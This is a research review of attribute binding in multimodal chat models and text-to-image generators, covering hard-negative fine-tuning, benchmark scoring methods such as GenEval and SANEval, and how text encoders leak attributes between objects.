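Another approach is to train a chat model on questions with wrong answers that are nearly right, as NegCLIP does with captions. Chodavarapu (2026) tried this in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, using LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from a new set of 2,860 about spatial relations, attributes, counting and how parts belong to wholes. Each has one correct answer and two wrong ones. For "What color is the handle in the image?", the correct answer is blue. One wrong answer, green, is the colour of another object in the picture, and the other, orange, is unrelated.

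Let $s^+$ be the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the correct answer, and let $s_1^-$ and $s_2^-$ be the same for the wrong answers. The loss is

$$L = -s^+ + 0.25\sum_{k=1}^{2}\max(0,\;0.5 - s^+ + s_k^-) - 0.3\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s_1^-}+e^{s_2^-}}$$

The first term trains the model to give the correct answer. The second penalises it unless the correct answer scores at least 0.5 higher than each wrong one, and the last rewards it for ranking the correct answer above both wrong ones.

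The hard negatives barely raised the score. LLaVA-1.5 scored 48.5% before training, 51.3% after training with only the first term, and 51.5% with all three. None of these gains was statistically significant.

The next table gives results with the full loss. The last two columns show accuracy on the spatial questions of CV-Bench, an independent test, with each question asked in both possible orders of its two answers:

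| Model | All new questions, before | After | Attributes, before | After | CV-Bench spatial, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.5% | 51.1% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 57.6% | 60.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 53.0% | 59.8% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 62.8% | 85.9% |
| Idefics2 | 52.2% | 52.6% | – | – | 63.8% | 69.8% |

Training didn't improve attribute binding in LLaVA-1.5 or LLaVA-NeXT. The test has only 105 attribute questions, so it could miss a small gain. But both models improved by less than a point on these questions even after training without the spatial questions, when attributes made up a larger share of the examples.

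Idefics2's accuracy on attribute questions did rise in tests that replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, from 52.4% to 59.7%, so it had learned something about which answers were likely. The same tests exposed a problem with the questions about parts and wholes, because six models answered 66 to 95% of them correctly without the photograph, much as text-only models could pass ARO.

The models did learn something about spatial relations. The CV-Bench gains came mostly from the spatial questions in training. When Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-NeXT only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", its accuracy on "above" and "below" rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions. This suggests that LLaVA-NeXT had learned more than how to use particular words. The effect was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5. On true-or-false questions about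 spatial relations, no model gained more than about three points.

Training also had the side effect of making LLaVA-1.5 more likely to say that an object was in a picture. On the hardest set of questions in a test of whether particular objects are present, it answered "yes" 43% of the time before training and 62% afterwards, although "yes" was correct for only half the questions. Training on the correct answers alone caused nearly as large a shift.

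The models' mistakes on attribute questions are weak evidence of misbinding. Before training, 62 to 77% of their wrong answers named the colour of another object instead of an unrelated colour. Random errors would give 50%, and the difference was statistically significant only for LLaVA-NeXT. A model might choose a colour because it appears somewhere in the picture, without attaching it to the wrong object.

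## How often do image generators put attributes on the wrong object?

Image generators now rarely put a colour on the wrong object when a prompt names two objects with one colour each. When people judged the images for one set of colour prompts, four open models from 2024 succeeded 93 to 97% of the time, compared with 40% for a model from 2023. Errors are still common with unusual shapes and textures and in long prompts. It's hard to say how many of these are binding errors, because most benchmarks count them together with missing objects and other faults, and none covered here measures how often two objects swap attributes.

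Early examples of this failure showed that it existed but not how common it was. OpenAI's own paper on DALL-E 2, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), showed the model mixing up the colours in "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and doing so more than OpenAI's earlier generator GLIDE. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tried 14 deliberately hard prompts and looked at ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one image that met the whole request, but no prompt produced ten. Feng and colleagues' example of a white bench and brown building, generated by Stable Diffusion, dates from the same year.

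### Three ways to score an image

Two benchmarks from 2023 became standard. T2I-CompBench, by Kaiyi Huang and colleagues, has 6,000 prompts, including sets for colour, shape and texture. Its scorer splits a prompt such as "a red cube and a blue sphere" into phrases, asks a question-answering model about each one, and multiplies the probabilities of "yes":

$$\text{score} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"a red cube?"}) \times P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"a blue sphere?"})$$

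The question-answering model used to score generated images processes the whole image for each question, so it has to match attributes to objects itself. A model that worked like a bag of words, registering the colors and shapes but not which belong together, would accept an image of a blue cube next to a red sphere for the prompt "a red cube next to a blue sphere."

GenEval, by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, isolates each object before checking its colour, because CLIP is poor at matching colours to objects. The benchmark has 553 short prompts in six categories, one of which gives two objects a colour each, as in "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave". An object detector finds the bus and the microwave and masks out the background. CLIP then classifies the colour of each object separately, from a list of ten. The image passes only if both objects are present and have the right colours.

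Newer benchmarks often use a checklist, in which a multimodal chat model receives the image and answers a separate question about each requirement. The score is the share of requirements the model marks as met. In some checklists the right answer is always "yes", which could inflate scores if the model tends to say yes. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found in *FineGRAIN* that chat models were more likely to approve an image if they had seen the prompt it was supposed to match.

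### When a missing object counts as a wrong colour

Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *SANEval*, combine a detector with a chat model. Their scorer would handle "a red cube and a blue sphere" like this:

1. A language model extracts the objects and their expected colours.
2. A detector looks for a cube and a sphere and cuts out each one it finds.
3. A chat model answers "What color is the cube?" and "What color is the sphere?" from the cut-outs. The questions don't reveal the expected colour.
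4. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it is to the expected colour.
5. The scorer averages the ratings and gives 0 to any object the detector didn't find.

If the generator draws a perfect red cube and no sphere, the "attribute binding" score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If it draws the cube correctly but makes the sphere red, the score is also about 0.5, although only this second image has a binding error. In a published example, an image for "a yellow peach and a lime ceiling" scored 0.5 because it had no ceiling.

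The next table compares this with other scoring rules, assuming that every detector and judge is perfect. The last column uses a rubric from *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026), which rates each object separately from 1 to 4:

| Image | SANEval | T2I-CompBench | GenEval | Rubric (cube, sphere) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | 1.0 | 1.0 | Pass | 4, 4 |
| Blue cube, red sphere | 0.0 | 0.0 | Fail | 2, 2 |
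| Red cube, red sphere | 0.5 | 0.0 | Fail | 4, 2 |
| Red cube only | 0.5 | 0.0 | Fail | 4, 1 |

Only the rubric gives each image a different score, because it reserves 1 for a missing object and 2 for an object with the wrong attribute. Averaging the two ratings hides much of this difference. SANEval's scorer also writes a note naming any missing object, but its benchmark scores don't include that information.

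### Two objects with two colours

In *Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues ran six open models on both 2023 benchmarks. Four were diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. The other two, both called Infinity, are autoregressive models that predict each level of detail from the coarser levels before it.

GenEval's other categories make it possible to estimate how much of a low score comes from binding. Let $T$ be the share of images that contain both objects when the prompt mentions no colours, and $C$ the share with the right colour when the prompt names a single coloured object. If a second colour caused no extra trouble, a model should get about $T \times C^2$ of the two-colour prompts right:

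| Model | Both objects ($T$) | One colour ($C$) | Two colours, expected | Two colours, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 50.5% | 80.1% | 32% | 9.3% |
| SDXL | 66.4% | 86.2% | 49% | 21.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 78.5% | 76.6% | 46% | 47.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 89.4% | 78.5% | 55% | 50.5% |
| Infinity-2B | 79.8% | 83.0% | 55% | 59.0% |
| Infinity-8B | 93.7% | 88.6% | 74% | 76.5% |

The two models from 2023, PixArt-α and SDXL (a large version of Stable Diffusion), do far worse than expected, as they would if they often put colours on the wrong object. The four newer models do about as well as expected. FLUX.1-dev fails more than half of the two-colour prompts, but missing objects and errors that also occur with a single object are enough to explain that. This estimate is rough because the categories use different prompts and the errors may not be independent.

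Human labels point the same way. Hayes and colleagues wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 types of failure and had people check each image for that type only. A colour prompt therefore tests colours, even if the image has other faults. One of them asks for a miniature red sheep driving a white car. These are the success rates for the three kinds of attribute:

| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture |
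|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 40.0% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 96.7% | 30.0% | 36.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 93.3% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96.7% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 93.3% | 60.0% | 43.3% |

The four newer models failed on only one or two colour prompts each, too few to rank them. The gap between them and SDXL is much too large to be due to chance.

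Shapes and textures are harder, but the low scores don't show that models attach them to the wrong object. One shape prompt describes a pyramid-shaped cloud above a circular lake, and one texture prompt describes a marble boat on a sea of sandpaper. A model that draws an ordinary cloud hasn't given the cloud's shape to the lake. Its training data may have included very few pyramid-shaped clouds. To distinguish binding errors from an inability to draw the object, a benchmark would need to test each unusual object on its own, as GenEval does with colours.

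### How GenEval drifted from human judgement

GenEval's scores have become less accurate as generators have improved. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models. Six of the models learned from long, detailed prompts, so Kamath and colleagues also tested these with GenEval prompts that a language model had expanded. Some of the results were:

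| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Human score, expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | – |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

GenEval's score was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also known as Nano Banana), Google's 2025 generator. Papers often claim progress based on differences of two or three points. GenEval also scores Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, while people rate Gemini slightly higher.

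Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to the detector and CLIP, which were trained on older kinds of images. In one image, the detector labelled a correctly drawn toothbrush as a bird. The detector also has trouble masking objects with holes, so background colours affect which colour CLIP assigns. A generator can therefore lose points for colour even when the object's colour is correct.

The human scores cover all six categories, so they don't measure colour binding separately, but they do put an upper limit on its failure rate. Gemini failed 3.3% of the expanded prompts. If the six categories count equally and every failure was on a two-colour prompt, Gemini still got about 80% of those right. The real figure is probably much higher, because models usually make more errors on counting and position. The best models rarely fail on simple prompts with two objects and two colours, though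 a user can't assume that every image will be right.

### What happens as prompts get longer

GenEval 2 replaces the old prompts with 800 harder ones, each containing 3 to 10 "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). For example, "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo" has five. The attributes are colours, materials and patterns, paired with objects at random, so a model can't rely on the usual pairings.

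People checked each atom in half of the images. The table shows the percentage of images with every atom right, using the original prompts. The last column raises Gemini's average accuracy per atom, 84.4%, to the power of the number of atoms, which gives the result we would expect if errors were independent:

| Atoms | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Gemini, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
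| 3 | 48% | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 28% | 46% | 58% | 51% |
| 5 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| 6 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 4% | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 8 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| 9 | 0% | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 0% | 2% | 4% | 18% |

Up to six atoms, Gemini does about as well as it would if its errors were independent, so longer prompts seem to be harder mainly because there is more to get right. Beyond six, it does worse than independent errors would predict, possibly because the parts of a long prompt interfere with each other, or because long prompts contain more counts and relations, which are harder than objects and attributes. Each result also comes from about 50 images, so 4% is only two successes.

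Attributes aren't the main source of errors in these prompts. Gemini got 99.0% of objects and 91.4% of attributes right, but only about 70% of counts and positions. FLUX.1-dev got 88.4% of objects right but only 68.3% of attributes. Kamath and colleagues say that many of the attribute errors occurred when a prompt gave different attributes to different objects. This suggests misbinding, but they don't report what proportion of the errors fit this pattern.

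Because human checking is slow, they also propose an automatic measure, Soft-TIFA. It asks an open chat model, Qwen3-VL, one question per atom. If $p_i$ is the probability that the chat model gives to the correct answer for atom $i$, the two versions of the score are

$$\text{atom level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{prompt level} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

Suppose an image gets three of four atoms right, and the four atoms have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. The atom-level score is their arithmetic mean, 0.73. The prompt-level score is their geometric mean, 0.46, which is lower because one low value reduces a geometric mean more than an arithmetic mean.

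Given one image that people accepted and one that they rejected, the prompt-level version of Soft-TIFA scores the accepted image higher 94.5% of the time. This compares with 92.4% for VQAScore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt, and 91.6% for the original TIFA, which uses a language model to write the questions. Soft-TIFA also remained more reliable on images from generators released after the chat model that judged them.

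The score is less reliable as a success rate, because the image in the example still adds 0.46 to the average even though a person would count it as a failure. Gemini's prompt-level score is 44.6%, but people judged only 31.0% of its images fully correct.

SANEval's scores need even more caution. On its simpler colour prompts, six commercial generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Nano Banana, scored between 0.55 and 0.63. The average was only 0.62 even for prompts with one object, where there is no second object to swap colours with. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from something else, such as objects that the generator left out or the detector missed, so these results don't show that the commercial generators make far more colour errors than the open models Hayes and colleagues tested. The scores also had a correlation of just 0.22 with human ratings, and 0.10 when Pramanik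 and colleagues didn't round the average ratings.

In SANEval, the colour score fell by about a third, from 0.62 to 0.41, between prompts with one object and prompts with more than ten. The shape score fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.37 to 0.13. These declines are more informative than the absolute scores. Crowding seems to affect both attributes, but SANEval also counts omitted objects as failures, and omissions probably become more common as a prompt names more objects.

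### The newest models

The broadest comparison comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Easier Painting than Thinking*. Their benchmark, T2I-CoReBench, has 1,080 prompts, and they tested 38 models with checklists judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One category, "multi-attribute", asks for about 20 visual elements in a single image. Newer models have improved substantially on it:

| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
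|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.1-dev | 60.3% | FLUX.2-dev | 83.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image | 75.9% | GPT-Image-1.5 | 83.4% |
| Google | Nano Banana | 77.9% | Nano Banana Pro | 85.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen-Image | 79.6% | Qwen-Image-2512 | 82.5% |

ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 had the highest score, 87.1%. Scores are the percentage of checklist items that are correct, so an image with three mistakes on a 20-item checklist scores 85%.

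Li and colleagues describe the category as binding many attributes to a single subject. With only one subject, a model can omit an attribute or draw it badly, but it can't put it on the wrong subject. The scores therefore measure how many details a model can draw correctly, which is related to attribute binding but not the same.

More recent tests cover newer models but don't isolate binding either. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), which uses very hard prompts, Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9% on the strict measure, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 at 14.9% and Nano Banana 2 at 12.4%. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 rose to 33.0%. Most of that gain came from rendering text and from prompts where the model had to work something out before drawing it, so the low scores are weak evidence about whether it mixes up two colours. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026)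 tests how well models including Qwen-Image-3.0 and FLUX.2 Max edit existing pictures.

Developers have also become less interested in the older benchmarks. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on an open generator, treats GenEval as a legacy test because scores are so high that small differences mean little, and because GenEval's rankings can differ widely from people's preferences. As a result, there is less evidence on simple attribute binding for the generators of late 2026 than for those of 2024. We can only infer from earlier generators' results that the newer ones are unlikely to swap colours often in two-object prompts.

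### Will larger models solve the rest?

In some model families, larger models score higher on attribute binding. Infinity's score on GenEval's two-colour prompts rose from 59.0% with 2 billion parameters to 76.5% with 8 billion. Its T2I-CompBench scores also rose, from 0.74 to 0.83 for colour, 0.64 to 0.75 for texture and 0.48 to 0.60 for shape. Shahabadi and colleagues call the role of scale "decisive" for these models, although they found much smaller gains in other categories, such as counting. On T2I-CoReBench's multi-attribute prompts, the three FLUX.2 models scored 77.1% with 4 billion parameters, 80.6% with 9 billion and 83.4% with 32 billion.

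Increasing a model's size helps less than moving to a newer generation. The 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model beats FLUX.1-dev by almost 17 points with a third of the parameters, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 gained nothing on the same prompts when it grew from 2 to 8 billion. The big improvement in colour binding between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came despite a drop from 3.5 to 2 billion parameters. One possible cause is a change in the text encoder, which Li and colleagues consider increasingly important.

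The choice between diffusion and autoregressive models doesn't explain the improvement either. Infinity-8B, an autoregressive model, had the best colour, shape and texture scores of the six models that Shahabadi and colleagues tested, and they suggest that the way it builds each level of detail on the previous one may help. But on T2I-CoReBench's multi-attribute prompts it scored 63.4%, almost the same as FLUX.1-schnell and well below the FLUX.2 diffusion models. Li and colleagues found that no type of model was consistently best.

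Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey published at the AI conference AAAI, argue that "simple scaling" cannot fix the way generators combine requirements. They give three reasons. Captions rarely say what is absent from a picture, attention works with continuous weights and is badly suited to discrete logic, and the usual metrics reward images that look plausible. They also claim that requirements interfere with each other. If $F$ is the success rate on prompts that combine counting, spatial relations and negation, they measure interference as

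$$\rho = \frac{F}{F_{\text{count}}\,F_{\text{spatial}}\,F_{\text{negation}}}$$

A value of 1 means the skills fail independently, and a lower value means combining them causes extra failures. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model that succeeds 70% of the time on each skill should succeed on 34% of combined prompts if the skills fail independently, but it succeeds on only about 20%.

A similar ratio for Gemini's GenEval 2 results is close to 1 for prompts of three to six atoms and falls to about 0.2 at ten atoms. These results fit the claim about interference for long prompts but not for short ones. Long prompts also contain a harder mix of atoms, which could produce the same pattern.

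Vatsa and colleagues' survey is more convincing about counting and negation than about attributes. It lists attribute binding among the skills that generators lack, but its analysis covers negation, counting and spatial relations. Recent models use attention with continuous weights and still get two colours right nearly every time. In Hayes and colleagues' tests, these models succeeded on 93 to 97% of colour prompts but failed every prompt in the main counting category and more than half of the prompts with negation.

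## How much of the generators' failure comes from the text encoder?

Part of the generators' failure comes from the text encoder, but nobody has measured how much for swapped attributes. Text encoders mix information from different parts of a prompt, and researchers can cause or correct errors in an image by changing only the encoder's output. The evidence is strongest for older generators that use CLIP's text encoder, and for words with two meanings, such as "bat". Generators that use a large language model instead of CLIP still make binding errors.

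### How a later word picks up an earlier colour

CLIP's text encoder lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In simplified form, one of its layers changes the vector $h_i$ of token $i$ to

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,W h_j$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one.

In "a red cube and a blue sphere", the embedding for "sphere" should draw on "blue", but nothing in the attention formula excludes "red". If "blue" gets a weight of 0.3 and "red" gets 0.2, the embedding draws two-thirds as heavily on "red" as on "blue".

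Feng and colleagues proposed the text encoder as a cause of binding errors in Stable Diffusion. They observed that the prompt "a yellow apple and red bananas" tends to produce yellow bananas, and suggested that the encoder had mixed "yellow" into the embedding for "bananas". That example is weak evidence, because most bananas are yellow anyway.

The second example from Feng and colleagues is better evidence. They encoded two prompts, "a red apple" and "a green bag and a red apple". The first produced an ordinary picture of a red apple. They then generated another image from the same random noise, but replaced the short prompt's embeddings with those of the same words from the longer prompt. The new image had an unnatural, solid green region. The input didn't include the embeddings of "green bag", so the green must have come from those of the remaining words. Feng and colleagues attribute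 it to "red". This single example shows that contamination can happen, but not how often.

In CLIP's text encoder, a word's embedding can only be affected by the words before it. In "a green bag and a red apple", "apple" can therefore absorb "green", but "bag" can't absorb "red". This can explain why a colour leaks onto a later object, but not why two objects swap colours. When Stable Diffusion drew a white bench and a brown building for "a brown bench in front of a white building", the embedding for "bench" contained nothing from "white". The white must have reached the bench some other way, such as through a wrong attention map or through the tokens that follow the prompt.

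### The tokens after the last word

Stable Diffusion extends every prompt to 77 tokens by adding an end-of-text token and then padding. These tokens come last, so their embeddings can draw on the whole prompt, and the denoiser attends to them as it does to words. When Feng and colleagues kept only one padding embedding, image quality was poor, but the overall layout and content were preserved.

Two papers from 2024 examined these tokens more closely. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, because they concern Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, which both use CLIP text encoders.

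Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, compared CLIP's embeddings for 60 objects with and without each of seven colours. They found what they call attribute bias, in which an object's embedding favours some colours over others. Each colour had a similar effect on "chair", but "black" and "white" changed "sheep" by very different amounts. The bias was stronger in the noun's embedding than in the end-of-text embedding. Zhuang and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's training loss acts directly only on the end-of-text embedding.

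They then tested which embeddings determine the colour in the image. They encoded "blue apple" and plain "apple" and combined embeddings from the two, always keeping the embedding for the word "blue":

- With the noun from "apple" and the end-of-text and padding tokens from "blue apple", the apple was still blue, though the image looked more like a painting than a photograph.
- With the noun from "blue apple" and the end-of-text and padding tokens from "apple", the image was realistic but the apple wasn't blue.

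The same thing happened with "black sheep". For these unusual combinations, the colour depended mostly on the tokens after the last word. The noun token mattered more for "green car". When the end-of-text and padding tokens had no colour information, the car was green if the noun token came from "green car", but not if it came from "car".

When a prompt describes two objects, the end-of-text and padding tokens have to carry both colours. In a prompt with a bird and a car, the attention maps for the two nouns didn't overlap, but those for the padding tokens mixed the two objects. Zhuang and colleagues attribute leaked colours and fused objects to this mixing. It could also explain full swaps, since padding tokens can carry a later colour to an earlier object. But the overlap alone doesn't prove that the tokens pair colours with the wrong objects, because a token that correctly encoded the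 whole scene would also have to influence both objects.

They also suggest that the end-of-text embedding behaves like a bag of words. But the probes of CLIP's caption embeddings recovered the colour-object pairings almost perfectly in captions with two coloured objects, which contradicts the strict version of this claim.

*Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested SDXL with the prompt "a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing a hat". When the denoiser received only the prompt's embedding for "dog", it often drew a dog in glasses. Across 100 images, a detector put the probability of sunglasses at 69.6%. The end-of-text tokens alone produced images that closely resembled those from the full prompt. The 69.6% figure shows that the embedding for "dog" contained information about the cat's sunglasses, but it doesn't show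 how often the full prompt puts sunglasses on the dog, because a single token is very unlike SDXL's normal input.

### How often do newer encoders mix up items?

In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination in a wider range of generators. Most of their results come from two versions of FLUX. The main text encoder in both is T5-XXL, a language model in which each token's representation can depend on the tokens before and after it.

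They divided 1,053 prompts from existing benchmarks into items, meaning words or fixed expressions that stand for one thing. To find out what an item's embeddings contain, they encoded the full prompt, kept the embeddings for that item, and replaced all the others with embeddings of padding. If the full prompt's embeddings are $h_1, \dots, h_N$, the padding's are $p_1, \dots, p_N$, and $S$ is the set of tokens to keep, the denoiser receives

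$$\tilde t_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } i \in S\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The chat model Qwen2-VL then judged what the resulting image showed.

One or two of an item's tokens usually carry its meaning. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican on its own. At least one token was enough to produce the item in 89% of cases. Among items with two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the item on their own. Removing these tokens reduced the share of prompts that FLUX-schnell got wrong from 16.5% to 13.0%, so some of them were contributing to errors. Kaplan and colleagues don't report how many of the corrected errors involved attributes.

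One study measured leakage between items by generating two images of each item, one from its embedding in the full prompt and one from a prompt that contained only that item. It counted leakage when another item from the full prompt appeared in the first image but not in the second. This happened in 10.65% of 15,950 pairs in FLUX-schnell. Leakage from earlier items to later ones was about as common as the reverse, as expected from an encoder that reads in both directions.

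Some of this sharing is harmless or even necessary. "Old" should affect "man" in "a portrait of an old man". After Kaplan and colleagues excluded pairs like that, 6.5% remained in FLUX-schnell and 3.1% in FLUX-dev. These estimates are rough, because Qwen2-VL agreed with people on only 81% of a small sample of such judgements.

The text encoder doesn't always put a colour in the embedding of the noun it describes. In FLUX, the embedding for "dog" in the prompt "a green dog" contained no visible green. An embedding that lacks the colour can't leak it to other objects, but it also doesn't specify the dog's colour. The denoiser has to get the colour from another token, so it can still apply it to the wrong object even when no noun's embedding contains the wrong colour.

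The other encoders behaved differently. Sana uses the language model Gemma as its text encoder, in which tokens affect only later tokens, as in CLIP. It had cross-item influence in 17.45% of pairs. A higher rate of influence doesn't mean more errors, because the influence can be between words that belong together. In "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", "black baseball" correctly affected "hat" and "flame" correctly affected "decal". In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, 55% of items had no token that could produce them alone, compared with 11% in FLUX. SDXL-Turbo's end-of-text token produced an image that matched the whole prompt 62% of the time, not far below the 73% for the full set of embeddings. This agrees with the two papers from 2024.

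### Replacing a contaminated item

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether leakage in the encoder causes errors in the finished image. They used 110 prompts in which an ambiguous word has only one sensible meaning. For "bats fly around a baseball stadium", FLUX drew baseball bats, and for "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", it drew a zebra crossing.

In 93% of cases, the ambiguous item's embedding from the full prompt produced the wrong meaning even when used alone, while encoding the item separately produced the right one. The error was therefore already in the embedding before the denoiser combined it with the rest of the prompt.

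They then put the separately encoded item back into the full prompt. For the zebra, they encoded "standing zebra" alone and used its embeddings in place of the contaminated ones. They compared this with RAG-Diffusion, which gives each item a box in the image and restricts attention to it. The table shows how often the wrong meaning appeared:

| Generator | Original prompt | RAG-Diffusion | Replaced embeddings |
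|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |
| FLUX-schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |

The replacement removed about three-quarters of the errors in FLUX-dev and 85% in FLUX-schnell. This is good causal evidence because the denoiser stayed the same. But Kaplan and colleagues selected prompts that had already produced the wrong meaning, so 79% and 94% aren't the rates for ordinary prompts.

These errors also differ from swapped attributes. In the bat example, the encoder encodes the wrong meaning of a word. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", each word has an obvious meaning, and the difficulty is matching each color to its object. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test their replacement on prompts like this. Feng and colleagues' method, which encodes each noun phrase separately, is similar to that replacement but less thorough, because it averages the effect of the clean embeddings with that of the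 original ones.

Google's Nano Banana made the same kind of mistake on 26% of the 110 prompts. Kaplan and colleagues couldn't inspect its embeddings, so they replaced the misleading context, such as by changing "baseball stadium" to "football stadium", and counted a mistake as leakage if this restored the right meaning. The rate rose to 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading one. They take this as evidence of leakage in the encoder, because in a forward-only encoder earlier tokens influence later ones but not the reverse. Later parts of the system could also be responsible. We can't compare the 26% directly with the rates for FLUX, because the tests differ and the prompts weren't chosen for Nano Banana's failures.

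### Can better embeddings show what went wrong?

Zhuang and colleagues provide the most direct test with colours. They adjust each noun's embedding so that it moves towards its own colour and away from the other one. For "cube" in "a red cube and a blue sphere", the new embedding is

$$\hat e = e + \alpha\,(e_{\text{red cube}} - e_{\text{cube}}) - \beta\,(e_{\text{blue cube}} - e_{\text{cube}})$$

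Here $e$ is the embedding for "cube" in the full prompt, and $e_{\text{red cube}}$ is its embedding in the short prompt "red cube". The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the change. In practice, the method averages the differences over five similar objects. In one example, making $\alpha$ and $\beta$ negative swapped the objects' attributes.

People checked ten images for each of 240 prompts with two coloured objects. Of the objects that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew, 59.1% had the right colour with the original text embeddings and 74.0% with the adjusted ones. Changing only the text embeddings therefore reduced the rate of wrong colours by more than a third.

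This doesn't mean the encoder caused a third of the errors, because a stronger signal for "red" could also make up for a weakness in the denoiser, as a more explicit prompt sometimes does. The encoder could also have caused some of the remaining errors, since the method leaves the padding tokens unchanged.

Arman Zarei and colleagues (2024) improved binding by training a linear projection of CLIP's text embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues cite their work as independent support for the view that these failures originate in the encoder. But a linear projection can only rearrange information, not restore what the encoder has lost. The improvement therefore suggests that CLIP's embeddings already contained information about which attribute belongs to which object, and that the denoiser wasn't using it well. This points to a poor fit between encoder and denoiser, which retraining either one might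 fix. LABCLIP similarly improved matching by applying a matrix, without retraining either of CLIP's encoders.

Steering the denoiser helps too. SynGen (2023) uses a grammar parser to find which colour word belongs to which noun, then adjusts the image during generation so that the two words' attention maps line up. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's colour score from 0.379 to 0.715 on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench. SynGen doesn't change CLIP's text embeddings, so they were evidently good enough to produce the right colours much more often, given better attention maps. But the parser supplied the pairings, so the result doesn't show that the denoiser could have obtained them from the embeddings.

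Omissions can be roughly divided into those caused by the text encoder and those caused by the denoiser. Kaplan and colleagues collected items that FLUX failed to draw from any of the items' own tokens, then used T5's decoder to turn each item's embedding into a written description. The description was accurate in 67% of cases. For example, it described "tuba" as a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece. In those cases, the encoder had represented the object, so the fault was probably in the denoiser. In the other 33%, the description was incomplete or wrong, which suggests a fault in the encoder. The division isn't exact, because T5's decoder may be able to read information that FLUX's denoiser can't. There is no similar estimate for swapped attributes.

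### Generators with language-model encoders

If CLIP's text encoder were the whole problem, replacing it with a language model should solve it. Yamaki and colleagues ran the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion and a small version of Sana on the same prompts, 300 for each kind of attribute, with ten images per prompt. The scores for the unmodified models run from 0 to 1:

| Generator | Text encoder | Colour | Shape | Texture |
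|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.417 |
| Sana 0.6B | Gemma 2 | 0.680 | 0.525 | 0.641 |

Sana is much better but still makes clear binding errors. For "a blue banana and a green vase", it drew the banana in its usual yellow and the vase in blue.

The comparison can't show how much of Sana's advantage comes from Gemma, because Sana also uses a transformer denoiser instead of the older convolutional design. To isolate the encoder's effect, someone would have to train the same denoiser on the same data with each encoder, and none of these studies did that.

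Yamaki and colleagues' own method offers a further clue. One part of it rewrites the prompt by adding "On the left side, a blue banana. On the right side, a green vase." in front of the original. Another part strengthens the steering of the attention maps. They removed each part in turn and measured the drop in the colour score:

| Part removed | Stable Diffusion | Sana |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | −0.021 | −0.065 |
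| Stronger steering | −0.032 | −0.012 |

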